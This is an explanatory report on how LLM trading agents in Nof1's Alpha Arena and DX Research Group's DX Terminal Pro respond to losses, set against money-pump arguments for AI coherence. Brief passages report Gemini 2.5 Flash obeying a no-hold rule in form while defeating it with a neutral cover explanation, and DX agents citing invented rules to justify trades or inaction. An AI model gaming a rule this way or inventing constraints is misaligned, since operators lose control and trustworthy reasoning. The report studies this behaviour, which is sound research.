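# Where AI trading agents adapt after on-chain losses: memory, developer patches or capital withdrawal

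## How a loss could make a trading agent more coherent

A trading agent is a language model that is connected to market data and a cryptocurrency wallet and chooses trades or transfers without a human approving each one. In 2025 and 2026, companies and hobbyists gave thousands of these agents real money to trade, and most of the agents lost money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents that one laboratory, DX Research Group, ran that year. In the first, 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. The second, which traded mostly simulated money at live prices, lost money overall.

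According to an argument older than today's language models, losses push AI systems toward consistent preferences. An agent with contradictory preferences will lose money to competitors through its trades, and will either change or disappear. If the argument is right, people can predict something about how advanced AI systems will behave without knowing how they were built. Trading agents are a good way to test this because their losses have dates and dollar amounts. But a language model does not learn from a loss as a person might, because the model itself does not change while it trades. Any correction has to happen in the text the agent stores, the software people maintain, or the amount of money each agent has to trade with.

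### What a trading agent is made of

The base model is the language model itself. Its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change while the agent trades. The harness is everything around the base model: the prompts, the tools the model can call, the limits, the checks on its orders and the storage for its memories. Many people build agents on a shared software framework, such as ElizaOS or OpenClaw, so one flaw or fix can reach agents with many different owners. The wallet holds the funds and the keys that authorize transactions. The operator is the person or firm that runs, configures or funds the agent.

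*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, the first of the two fleets. Each user put ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into a "vault", a program on a blockchain that held the money for one agent. Every few minutes, the harness assembled a prompt from current prices, the agent's holdings, its recent actions and the user's instructions, and sent it to the base model, Qwen3-235B. The model had to answer with exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Software submitted an order only if it named a permitted token, the balance covered it, and it stayed within limits on size and price. The agent's side of the system could swap tokens but not withdraw money. The user could withdraw unspent ether, rewrite the strategy or pause the agent, but could not pick individual trades.

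In a system like this, an agent's preferences come partly from its operator. Barton and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a permanent holding strategy but sets the holding-style control to short. An agent that tries to obey both instructions will contradict itself because the user's instructions conflict.

Operators also keep a good deal of power. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet gives an agent automation but not autonomy, because whoever runs the servers can still shut the servers down. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists wallets with further built-in controls, such as spending limits, approved counterparties and time locks.

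### Why the loss is usually final

A bad trade is final in almost any market, and on a blockchain, so are mistakes and thefts. Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that nobody can roll back a finalized transaction without violating the assumptions the network relies on to agree about its ledger, and that whoever holds the signing key controls the funds. A thief with the key therefore has the same power as the owner. Credit card users have a right to dispute a payment, but the US Federal Trade Commission warns in *What To Know About Cryptocurrency* that someone who pays in cryptocurrency can usually get the money back only if the recipient returns it.

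Some on-chain losses are reversed. In May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who run the computers that confirm transactions, froze most of the money before the attacker could move it. Jakobson reported in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that they then voted to restore $162 million. The Sui Foundation's *Cetus Incident Response Onchain Community Vote* puts the yes vote at 90.9% of the stake. An agent that sends a few thousand dollars to the wrong address is unlikely to get a refund this way, and without one, the only thing anyone can change is what the agent does next.

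### Coherence and the money pump

An agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent enough that one can describe it as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the exact condition in *Money-Pump Arguments*. There must be a function $u$ such that the agent likes option $X$ at least as much as option $Y$ exactly when

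$$\sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under option $X$. For options with finitely many possible outcomes, four conditions together guarantee that such a function exists:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
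- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

A coherent agent doesn't have to want money, and it can hold false beliefs and go broke. Coherence also doesn't determine what an agent should prefer. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) points out that three pizza toppings can be ranked in six consistent ways, and that the argument against circular preferences doesn't favor any of them.

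A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences, that leaves it with less than it started with. Suppose an agent prefers token A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a 1% fee to swap a token for one it prefers. If it starts with A and prices don't change, it swaps A for C, C for B, and then B for A. It now holds A again, but has only about 97% of its original stake. After ten rounds, or thirty swaps, it has 0.99^30 of that stake, or about 74%.

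An agent with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody sets out to exploit it, because the exchange charges a fee on every swap. DX Terminal Pro charged 2.3% per swap and called on each agent 12 to 15 times an hour. At that rate, such an agent could have made thirty swaps in two to two and a half hours and been left with about half its money.

An agent that foresees the whole series of trades can escape this simple version. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, such an agent reasons backward from the last trade, sees that accepting B would lead to A minus the fee, and stops at C. Gustafsson replies with a version that asks for the payment first. The agent can pay a little to keep A at once, or refuse and face further offers. It foresees that those offers would leave it with B, which it likes less than A minus the payment. So it pays to keep A, which it could have kept for free by turning down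 every trade.

A trader can also lose money by having inconsistent attitudes to risk. Yudkowsky adapts a psychology experiment in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first with a coin flip added beforehand, where losing the flip means getting nothing. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the flip to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if they win the flip, another penny to switch back.

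Economists can test real choices for coherence. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who spends 11 on one bundle of goods when a second bundle would have cost 8, and later spends 9 on the second when the first would have cost 7. Each purchase implies a preference that the other contradicts. A middleman who bought each bundle at the lower price and sold it to the shopper at the higher one would make 5 on sales of 20. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler test for language models. The model chooses between A and B, then between B and C. If those answers form a chain, the test checks whether the model's choice between A and C agrees with it. Strong evidence that a loss had made a trading agent more coherent would require tests of this kind before and after the loss.

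### The argument from competition

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of the case. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to approximate rational economic behavior. In a talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that other agents push an agent toward rationality because adversaries have an incentive to find its irrationalities and take its money. Yudkowsky's essay argues that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of utilities is following a strategy that some other available strategy strictly beats. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that money-pump conclusions rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

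Applied to trading agents, the argument has four steps:

1. Incoherent agents lose to others.
2. The losses cause a change.
3. The change is toward coherence.
4. The change lasts and generalizes.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Agents may lose money to fees or bad luck rather than to a rival exploiting a contradiction in their preferences. A loss may change nothing if the harness keeps no record of it and no person is watching. If something does change, the agent may only trade less, or its developer may add a spending cap that limits the damage without changing the agent's preferences. A real improvement may disappear in the next software update or cover only the trade that went wrong.

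Omohundro himself saw a limit to which flaws competition can remove. In his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month. Birds had not evolved among such bumpers, so natural selection had never removed the flaw. He said that economics and evolution put pressure only on behaviors that competitors are currently exploiting. He expected self-improving AI to close this gap by examining its own structure and finding weaknesses before anyone used them. A trading agent with fixed weights can improve itself this way only to the extent that its harness lets it rewrite its own stored text or code. Otherwise, people have to make the improvements.

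### The three channels

A loss can lead to a correction through a memory channel, a developer channel or a capital channel.

| Channel | What changes | Who makes the change | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stored text | The agent, or software that logs its trades | Usually one agent, for as long as the record survives and enters the prompt |
| Developer | Code, prompts and limits | The people who maintain the harness or framework | Every agent that runs the new version |
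| Capital | Shares of money among agents | Operators, investors and the results of trading | The population, without changing how any one agent decides |

In the memory channel, the harness saves trades, results or notes and later places some of these records in the base model's context, where the model has to use them well. Memory can fail to help because the harness never saved or retrieved the relevant record, or because the record was wrong. Barton and colleagues report that in DX Terminal Pro, retrieving old text by its similarity to the present situation often made the model more likely to invent things, since the market and the user's settings had changed. They observed this outside their main evaluation, but it led them to keep memory short, recent and labeled by source.

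In the developer channel, people read the logs, decide what went wrong and change the harness or framework. The team behind DX Terminal Pro revised its prompt 24 times in about three weeks before launch. Such changes can help agents that never suffered the loss, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem. Developers generally aim to stop losses, so any gain in coherence is a side effect. Replacing the base model with a newer one is also part of this channel, since a person makes that choice for every agent on the system.

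The capital channel works even if every agent keeps deciding exactly as before. An agent that loses has less to trade with, and its operator may withdraw the rest. If incoherent agents lose more often, a larger share of the capital ends up with more coherent agents. Economists use the term "market selection" for the general hypothesis that markets shift wealth from traders who decide badly to traders who decide well. An operator who refills a losing agent's wallet cancels the effect for that agent.

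People who fund agents may also select for traits other than good judgment. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether natural selection is a good guide to the future of AI, compares selection by foresighted humans to animal breeding and suggests that people might favor traits such as docility even in a ruthless market. By the same reasoning, an agent could keep its funding because it is obedient or popular, regardless of its trading record.

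### Losses through error, theft and bad luck

Most recorded losses by trading agents have some cause other than inconsistent preferences. One test is whether a perfectly coherent agent with the same information and beliefs could also have lost the money. Such an agent could lose a sensible bet, or send away too much because it was wrong about its balance, but it would not pay thirty fees to end up with the same assets it started with.

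Theft is less simple, because a thief does exploit a weakness. Many thefts from agents use prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats an outsider's text as an instruction. This is a serious defect in how an agent decides whose instructions to follow, but an agent can have it whether or not its preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson makes the related point, in discussing money pumps, that being exploited by someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

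The second DX Research Group fleet provides an example of ordinary losses. Its agents traded perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed exposure. Barton and colleagues found that the agents borrowed just as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones and tended to buy what had already risen. Of the positions that were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first 24 hours, 49.3% closed at a loss. An agent with a consistent utility function but mistaken beliefs about prices and risk could do all of this. The study measured sizing, timing and exits and did not look for preference cycles. Such cycles may have contributed to the losses, but they aren't needed to explain what the study found.

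Classifying a loss usually requires more than the public ledger, which records a transfer but not the reason for it. With full logs of prompts and responses, the DX Terminal Pro team could distinguish a confused model from a contradictory user strategy or an out-of-date memory, which had all looked the same in totals of missed trades. The kind of loss also affects what a repair can be evidence for. A new check on outgoing transfers may save an operator a great deal of money after a theft, but the agent can still have incoherent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

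## Alpha Arena: six models trading without a record of their past trades

From October 18 to November 3, 2025, the research company Nof1 ran a public trading contest called Alpha Arena. It gave six language models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange where outsiders can verify every trade. Two models made a profit, but the six together lost more than a quarter of the money.

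Alpha Arena's design allowed little adaptation through memory or capital withdrawal. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published during the season, the models had "no access to prior state–action history", which limited their ability to learn from mistakes. Nof1 also didn't move money from losing models to winning ones. Changes came mainly from Nof1's staff, who reworked the prompt many times before launch and again for the next season.

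### One decision, from prompt to order

Two of the models were Chinese (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1) and four were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Nof1 told all six to maximize profit and gave them the same instructions and market data, but no news. The harness sent each model a new prompt every two to three minutes. For each of six cryptocurrencies, the model could go long (bet that the price would rise), go short (bet that it would fall), hold or close its position. It could not add to an open position or reduce it.

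Nof1 published the prompts and responses for one of Claude's trades. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on October 19, Claude's prompt listed the last ten bitcoin prices at three-minute intervals, ending at $107,982.50, along with standard indicators of trend and momentum, and then similar data for the other coins. The prompt also showed that Claude's account was worth $10,258.87, a gain of 2.59%, and had one open position, a leveraged bet on the coin XRP that was up $493. It listed that position with the exit plan Claude had written when it made the bet.

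Claude checked the XRP position against its plan, looked over the other coins and decided to buy bitcoin. It had to answer in a fixed format, with a short justification and these fields:

| Field | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| Action | Buy to enter (go long) |
| Coin and quantity | 0.62 bitcoin |
| Leverage | 20 times |
| Profit target | $111,000 |
| Stop loss | $106,361 |
| Condition that cancels the plan | A four-hour momentum indicator falls below 40 |
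| Money at risk | $997 |
| Confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.72 |

This was an aggressive bet. The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times the account, though with leverage Claude had to put up only about $3,300. A 1.5% fall in bitcoin's price would have triggered the stop loss and cost Claude about a tenth of its money.

The price rose instead. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, Claude checked the position 443 times and held it each time. Then bitcoin reached the profit target and the position closed automatically. Claude stuck to its plan without any memory of having made it. The harness copied the plan into every prompt, and Claude agreed with it every time.

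### What a losing trade left behind

The harness kept an exit plan only while the position was open. In the prompts that Nof1 published, the account section lists open positions, available cash, account value, total return and the Sharpe ratio (a measure of return per unit of risk), but not closed trades. After a stop loss, the prompt would therefore show that the account had less money, but not which trade had lost it or why the model had made that trade. Nothing in the prompt would discourage the model from making the same trade again three minutes later.

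Even the short record the models did get sometimes confused them. GPT-5 was unsure how to apply a phrase from its own exit plan. A smaller Qwen model, which Nof1 also tested, had planned to take profit at a 0.5% gain but wrote down a price only about 0.3% above its entry. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated and held the position. Nof1 thinks more context might fix some of these cases, but it sees a deeper problem in keeping an agent consistent with its earlier statements.

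Nof1 also tried a version of the harness that showed the model its past actions and temporarily barred it from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The private reasoning of the test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then complied with the rule but defeated its purpose by issuing a command to set a new trading plan, giving a neutral explanation for it, and going back to holding. Nof1 does not report whether seeing past actions improved the model's trading. The controlled memory experiments covered later address that question.

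### What the developers changed before launch

Three of Nof1's changes to the prompt came from specific failures in trial runs.

The first arose because early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them as oldest to newest, even when the prompt included a note about the order, so they mistook falling prices for rising ones. The error went away after Nof1 reversed the list. This was a factual mistake that even a perfectly coherent agent could have made.

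The next failure is closer to incoherence. Nof1 had used "free collateral" and "available cash" to mean the same thing, and the models behaved inconsistently, sometimes guessing correctly and sometimes failing to decide. An agent with one utility function that understood both terms would make the same choice under either. Nof1 wrote that the ambiguity was understandable and that the real issue was the models' brittle response to it. It clarified the definitions, which removed one trigger but did not make the models less brittle.

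Nof1's clearest response to losses concerned fees. In early runs, the models traded too often and took profits smaller than the cost of trading. Nof1 then required an exit plan for every position, encouraged fewer and larger bets, introduced leverage and tied bet size to the model's stated confidence. It says the new output fields improved performance, but gives no figures. The confidence rule looks like a weak part of this fix, because Nof1 also found that stated confidence seemed unrelated to trading results. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, regardless of their results.

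Trading at a loss after fees resembles a money pump, but a model that underestimated its costs would do the same. An instruction to trade less would help the model whether or not its preferences were consistent.

### Who won, and whether it was luck

News outlets published two sets of final balances. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) lists the balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and notes that the contest's website showed worse ones. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, which implies the balances in the middle column below.

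| Model | Final balance, from Protos | Final balance, from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |
| Combined loss | 28.0% | 29.5% |

The Protos figures are probably more accurate. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, which cites the organizers, reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which matches only the Protos balance. Both sets of figures have the same two winners and the same model in last place.

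Fees explain only part of the losses. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, a bit less than a quarter of what it lost. Qwen paid more, $1,654, on only 43 trades, because its positions were large. Nof1's advice to make fewer, larger bets therefore did not guarantee low fees.

The winners may have been lucky. On October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated a trader who bet at random on the same coins, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. In about 10% of the simulations, the random trader did as well as the best model had by that date. If six such traders had competed independently, at least one would have done that well in nearly half of all contests. A week later most of the gains had vanished, and Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than random trading.

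Over the season, Qwen's share of the six models' total money rose from 17% to 28%, partly because it made a profit but mostly because four of the other models lost so much. Market selection is supposed to shift capital this way, but over 17 days it can easily reward a lucky trader. Nof1 then reset the shares by giving every model $10,000 again for the next season.

### Season 1.5: more changes, similar losses

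The next season, which Nof1 called Season 1.5, ran from November 20 to December 3, 2025. The models now traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks such as Tesla and Nvidia, along with the Nasdaq-100 index. There were eight contestants, including the newer GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20. Nof1 had substantially revised the prompt and harness, and had added news and company fundamentals to the data. Each model ran four separate accounts of $10,000, one in each of these modes:

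- New Baseline used the revised prompt without special restrictions.
- Monk Mode stressed preserving capital, set limits on risk and encouraged the model to trade less.
- Situational Awareness showed the model its ranking and told it to aim for first place.
- Max Leverage forced it to borrow heavily on every trade.

Overall, the results did not improve. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the models together lost about a third of the money, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 achieved the best result, in Situational Awareness. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. A Chinese-language review, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), puts Grok's return in that mode at 34.59%. It adds that the experiment can't show whether Grok traded so little because it could see its rivals or because of market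 conditions.

It is hard to tell from the two seasons whether Nof1's revisions helped, because the market, data, prompt, harness and some of the models all changed at once. Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 traded in both seasons, and all three did worse in New Baseline than in the first season. Qwen went from a gain of 22% to a loss of about 41%. The revised harness may have been worse, or the new market may have been harder for these models.

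The comparison between modes is more useful, since the same models traded in the same market at the same time. Lu, in *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper, collected the profit and loss of seven of the eight models in two of the modes:

| Model | New Baseline | Monk Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 |
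| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 |

All seven models did better in Monk Mode than in New Baseline, losing about $700 on average instead of about $4,100. This is the best evidence from Alpha Arena that developers can cut an agent's losses by changing its instructions. Lower fees account for only about a sixth of the difference, so most of it must have come from smaller losses on the trades themselves.

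The Monk Mode result is weaker evidence that the models made better decisions. When most bets lose, an agent can lose less just by risking less. Monk Mode also changed several instructions at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Each model had only one account per mode, and balances moved a lot from day to day. DeepSeek's Monk Mode account was $1,790 ahead on December 10, but only $730 ahead in Lu's totals, which include trading before and after the official season.

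Some habits persisted despite the losses and the new prompts. In the first season, Claude almost never went short, while Gemini often did. According to Azhang, cited in the Bloomberg article, Claude still tended to go long in the latest run and Gemini readily went short. A preference for betting on rising prices isn't incoherent, but one might expect heavy losses to change that habit if they were shaping how these models trade.

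Nof1 acknowledges that one short season can prove little. Rankings changed from one run to the next, and Nof1 found the models highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in the prompt. According to Sina, small changes in wording could affect how often a model traded, how much it bet and in which direction. Prompt edits are therefore a powerful way for developers to change a model's trading, but their effects are hard to control. A developer who rewrites one sentence to stop a loss may accidentally change other behavior, and would need many repeated runs to find out.

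### Season 2 and the new money

Nof1 still attracted investors after the losses. In May 2026, SUI Group, a listed company that invests in the Sui cryptocurrency, announced that it had co-led a $15 million funding round for the firm. SUI Group's press release cited the agents' poor record, six profitable results out of 32, as support for Nof1's view that today's models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade well.

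Nof1 plans to use its own models in Season 2 and give them web search, more time to reason and the ability to take several steps before acting. The season had not started as of late November 2026. Sina reports that the company eventually wants to train models in live markets, so that trading results would change their weights. Losses would then affect the base model itself, but only when developers trained and released a new version. Sina also points out that mistakes with real money cost too much for a model to make them on the scale that training normally requires.

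## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents whose developers stopped making changes at launch

Before DX Research Group let its agents trade real money, it spent about three weeks revising its prompt, replaying the same market situations and measuring the effect of each change in wording. It then froze the software, and from February 26 to March 18, 2026, 3,505 agents traded in DX Terminal Pro under a prompt that the developers had agreed not to change.

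The repairs greatly reduced the failures they targeted in tests, but did not make the agents profitable. The median vault returned 0.492 times its stake, a loss of about half.

### The tournament

On the second day of trading, the company DXRG (2026) announced that more than 1,500 people had deposited $6.1 million. Deposits eventually reached 4,984 ether. The agents traded 12 memecoins on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum. Memecoins are tokens with no business behind them, and their prices depend on attention. Each swap cost 2.3%, so a token's price had to rise about 4.8% for an agent to break even after buying and selling it.

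Under a rule called reaping, the system eliminated the token with the lowest total market value at intervals and spent the money left in its trading pool on the leading token. Holders of the eliminated token received a share of the leading token as compensation. The last remaining token would then open to human traders.

Users steered their agents with five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could also write instructions in plain language. The tool documentation, skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro*, describes a limit of eight at a time, each with a priority and an expiry date. Every agent ran on the same base model, so differences between agents came from these settings and instructions, what each agent already held, and chance.

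### How the team corrected its prompt

Barton and colleagues describe a loop that they repeated through 24 revisions:

1. Run a version of the prompt on a test population, typically about 2,000 agents making many decisions in a row.
2. Look for strange behavior in the trading totals and in the agents' written reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 4,900 samples of reasoning by what had driven each decision.
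3. Trace the behavior to a particular feature of the prompt or the software.
4. Make a narrow change, such as moving a sentence or deleting a number.
5. Measure again on the same situations.

For the last step, the team had 3,000 saved situations, each with its market data, holdings, user instructions and slider settings. Only the prompt changed between runs, so a difference in behavior probably came from the prompt. Nof1 could not separate causes this way when it compared its two seasons.

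The team that built the system also chose the measures and reported the results. Outsiders can check the live trades on the blockchain, but they must rely on the team's report for the tests before launch.

The developers also made these corrections before the users' losses, after seeing agents misbehave in trials. Omohundro expected self-improving AI to do this work for itself, but here people did it, and the agents only produced logs.

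### One sentence in two places

In the cleanest test, the team moved the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from paragraph 8 of the prompt in version 2.8 to paragraph 1 in version 2.9. The agents mentioned fees in 3% of the reasoning samples before the move and 74% after it. The wording, the model and the market data were the same.

An agent that understood the sentence and had one consistent utility function would give the fee the same weight wherever it appeared. The test measured only whether a model mentioned the fee, which it can do without letting the fee affect the trade. But the team found a similar effect on actions. It had placed the user's high-priority instructions after general advice on pacing, and in 68.6% of the cases where an agent held off, that advice was still blocking it. The team fixed this by putting the exceptions to the pacing advice before the advice itself.

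Agents sometimes paid too much attention to fees. When they read about the fee before the market, they often declined to trade because of it, and at one point fees were the reason for 32.5% of all decisions to hold off. After the team stopped presenting the fee as the first rule and put it beside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, that share fell below 10%.

Each of these repairs used the model's sensitivity to order without removing it. The model would presumably react just as strongly if a later edit moved the sentence again.

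### The other failures

| Failure | Before | After | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing rules to justify sales | 57% of sell decisions | 3% | Removed law-like wording and banned made-up rules |
| Misreading the elimination rule | 42.9% of capital in use | 78.0% | Explained the compensation before the price crash |
| Reading rough numbers as targets | The highest activity setting traded less than the middle one | Higher settings traded more | Replaced numbers with comparisons |
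| Trading to a fixed rhythm | No rate given | Less common in samples | Banned fixed schedules and filtered repetitive memories |

The invented rules had official-sounding names such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". Stored memories could make the problem worse, because an agent that saw its own earlier decisions might treat them as precedent and keep paying fees to obey a rule that never existed. To counter this, the team added wording to the prompt saying that past decisions were context and did not bind the agent.

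Barton and colleagues also call open-ended memory "not obviously helpful" and say that retrieving older text often made the model more likely to invent things. The harness already supplied current information on every call, which left little for older text to add. They give no figures for the effect of retrieval, so this is the developers' observation rather than the result of a controlled test.

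The elimination rule caused the most dramatic failure. When the system eliminated a token called DOGPANTS in a trial, its price crashed, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Many of them might have done better to keep the token and collect the compensation payout. The prompt had described the crash before the payout, and the agents took the crash as proof that their bet had failed. The team then inserted the rule almost as worded in the project's white paper, with the payout first, and left the decision to the agents. This affected the trading figures more than any other change before launch. The fix corrected a belief rather than a preference, since even a coherent agent could have sold if it misunderstood the payout.

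Agents misread some of the numbers in their instructions. To set a gentle pace, the team gave each activity level a minimum share of turns on which to do nothing, but the agents treated the minimum as a goal. Agents at level 5, which was meant to be the most active, traded on 8.3% of their turns, compared with 10.7% at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4. Similarly, some agents read permission to put "up to 33%" into a token as an order to hold exactly a third, and traded back toward that share turn after turn. This misreading led them to keep paying fees to restore the same holdings, which from outside can look much like falling victim to a money pump.

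The final prompt also had rules against pointless round trips. An agent was supposed to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a token it had just sold, and never to sell just to rebuy. Such rules would slow the losses of an agent with circular preferences without changing those preferences.

### What stayed open after the freeze

During the 21 days, the team held the model, its settings, the hardware, the prompt template and the order checks constant. The template that Barton and colleagues print comes from the final day and describes the tournament as being in its last stage, which seems slightly at odds with a constant template. However, the template could switch passages on and off automatically, so this does not necessarily mean that somebody edited it.

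Users could still change their own agents' sliders and instructions, which worked like small developer patches for each agent. The agents also had some memory of their trades, but it was limited. The printed template lists recent actions with their time and details but has no field for their outcomes. The prompt gave the current profit or loss only for tokens the agent still held. After an agent sold at a loss, the list showed the sale but not the size of the loss. Alpha Arena's prompts had a similar gap.

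Some of the repairs still worked when agents traded with real money. Agents traded on more of their turns at each higher activity setting, from 2.8% at the lowest to 16.8% at the highest. The trade-size slider worked even better, raising the share of their available ether that agents spent at a time from about 2% to about 95%.

### Herding and losses

On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within a single hour. The agents could not talk to each other, but they read the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum that the next agent saw. Agents also sold in waves, the largest of which was 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. The team counted 3,878 times when at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes.

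About 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents were taking the opposite side in the same token. The agents all used the same model, but their different sliders, instructions and holdings were enough to make them trade in opposite directions.

According to the follow-up paper by Barton and colleagues, the agents' portfolios also grew more alike, with the average overlap between two portfolios (the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held) rising from 0.304 to 0.473. The tournament kept eliminating tokens, and with fewer left to hold, overlap would tend to rise even among agents that chose at random. The increase therefore doesn't show that the agents converged on a better strategy.

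Only 16.2% of the vaults finished in profit. Fees probably caused a small part of the losses. They came to roughly $460,000 on about $20 million of trading volume, less than 8% of the money deposited by the second day. Small vaults that traded constantly may have paid a much larger share of their deposits in fees, but most of the typical vault's loss must have come from falling prices of the tokens it bought.

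An agent that never traded would have kept its whole stake and ended with twice as much as the median agent. Yet the team had counted reluctance to trade as a failure and a rise in the capital put to work as progress. That was reasonable for a trading tournament, since people who fund an agent presumably want it to trade. But it meant that the developers' repairs moved the agents toward what the developers measured, which was neither profit nor coherence. Nobody ran the unrepaired prompt with real money, so we can't tell whether the repairs raised or lowered users' returns.

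### Did the agents learn to stop inventing rules?

One figure did improve while the harness, including the prompt, was frozen. Barton and colleagues report that agents cited invented rules in 13.3% of trades early in the tournament and in 6.1% three weeks later. If the agents were learning from experience, we would expect to see it in this figure.

Learning probably doesn't explain the improvement. The model's weights were fixed and the memory section held only recent actions, so agents had little way to accumulate three weeks of experience. The improvement was also limited to trades. When agents decided to do nothing, they cited invented rules in 41% to 54% of cases throughout the tournament. An agent that had learned to distrust invented rules should have relied on them less in both kinds of decision.

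A changing mix of agents and situations could produce the same drop. Users could pause their agents or withdraw their money, and if the agents most prone to inventing rules stopped trading first, the average would fall even though no agent had improved. Users may have rewritten vague instructions, which would have given the agents real rules to cite. The market also had fewer tokens and different choices in the last week than in the first. Separating these possibilities would require following the same agents under unchanged settings, or replaying early situations with the agents' final memories. Barton and colleagues report neither. They treat the invented rules as evidence that memory contaminates decisions.

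The live figures also weaken the evidence for the most impressive repair, the new wording that cut invented rules to 3% of sell decisions in tests. In production, agents initially used invented rules in 13.3% of all trades, and they used them in about half of their decisions to hold off. The two papers may count invented rules differently, and sales are only some of the trades. Still, the repair seems to have worked far better on the decisions the team was measuring than on others.

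### Users who gave concrete instructions

Because the developers stopped making changes at launch, any deliberate correction had to come from users. In the first paper, users who specified when to sell or which settings to change made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who asked the agent to outperform or to pick winners. In the second, Barton and colleagues give the same figure but compare owners who wrote concrete, numeric instructions with "the median", so it is uncertain which comparison the figure describes.

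Of the 87 owners who never used the chat and worked only through the sliders and the strategy page, about 36 (41%) finished in profit. Luck alone would rarely raise the rate from 16% to 41% in a group that size. But this was the best of the groups the team looked at, and the best of several groups tends to look better than it is. The agents also traded in herds, so these 87 results carry less information than 87 independent ones would.

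These findings are observational. Users chose how clearly to write their instructions, and those who wrote precise exit rules may also know more about trading, watch the market more closely or deposit at better times. Barton and colleagues make the same point. They also found that users who wrote mainly in Chinese profited more often than those who wrote in English, but could not separate language from how active those users were or how specific their instructions were.

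Even if clear instructions caused the better results, that would not show that losses led to corrections. Showing that would require knowing whether users rewrote their instructions after losing money, and whether their agents then did better than similar agents whose users changed nothing. The settings were public and dated, so someone could try this analysis, but neither paper reports it.

### What the withdrawals mean

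By the team's count, users withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they had deposited, or 92%. This could look like adaptation through capital withdrawal, with users taking their money out of agents that had performed poorly.

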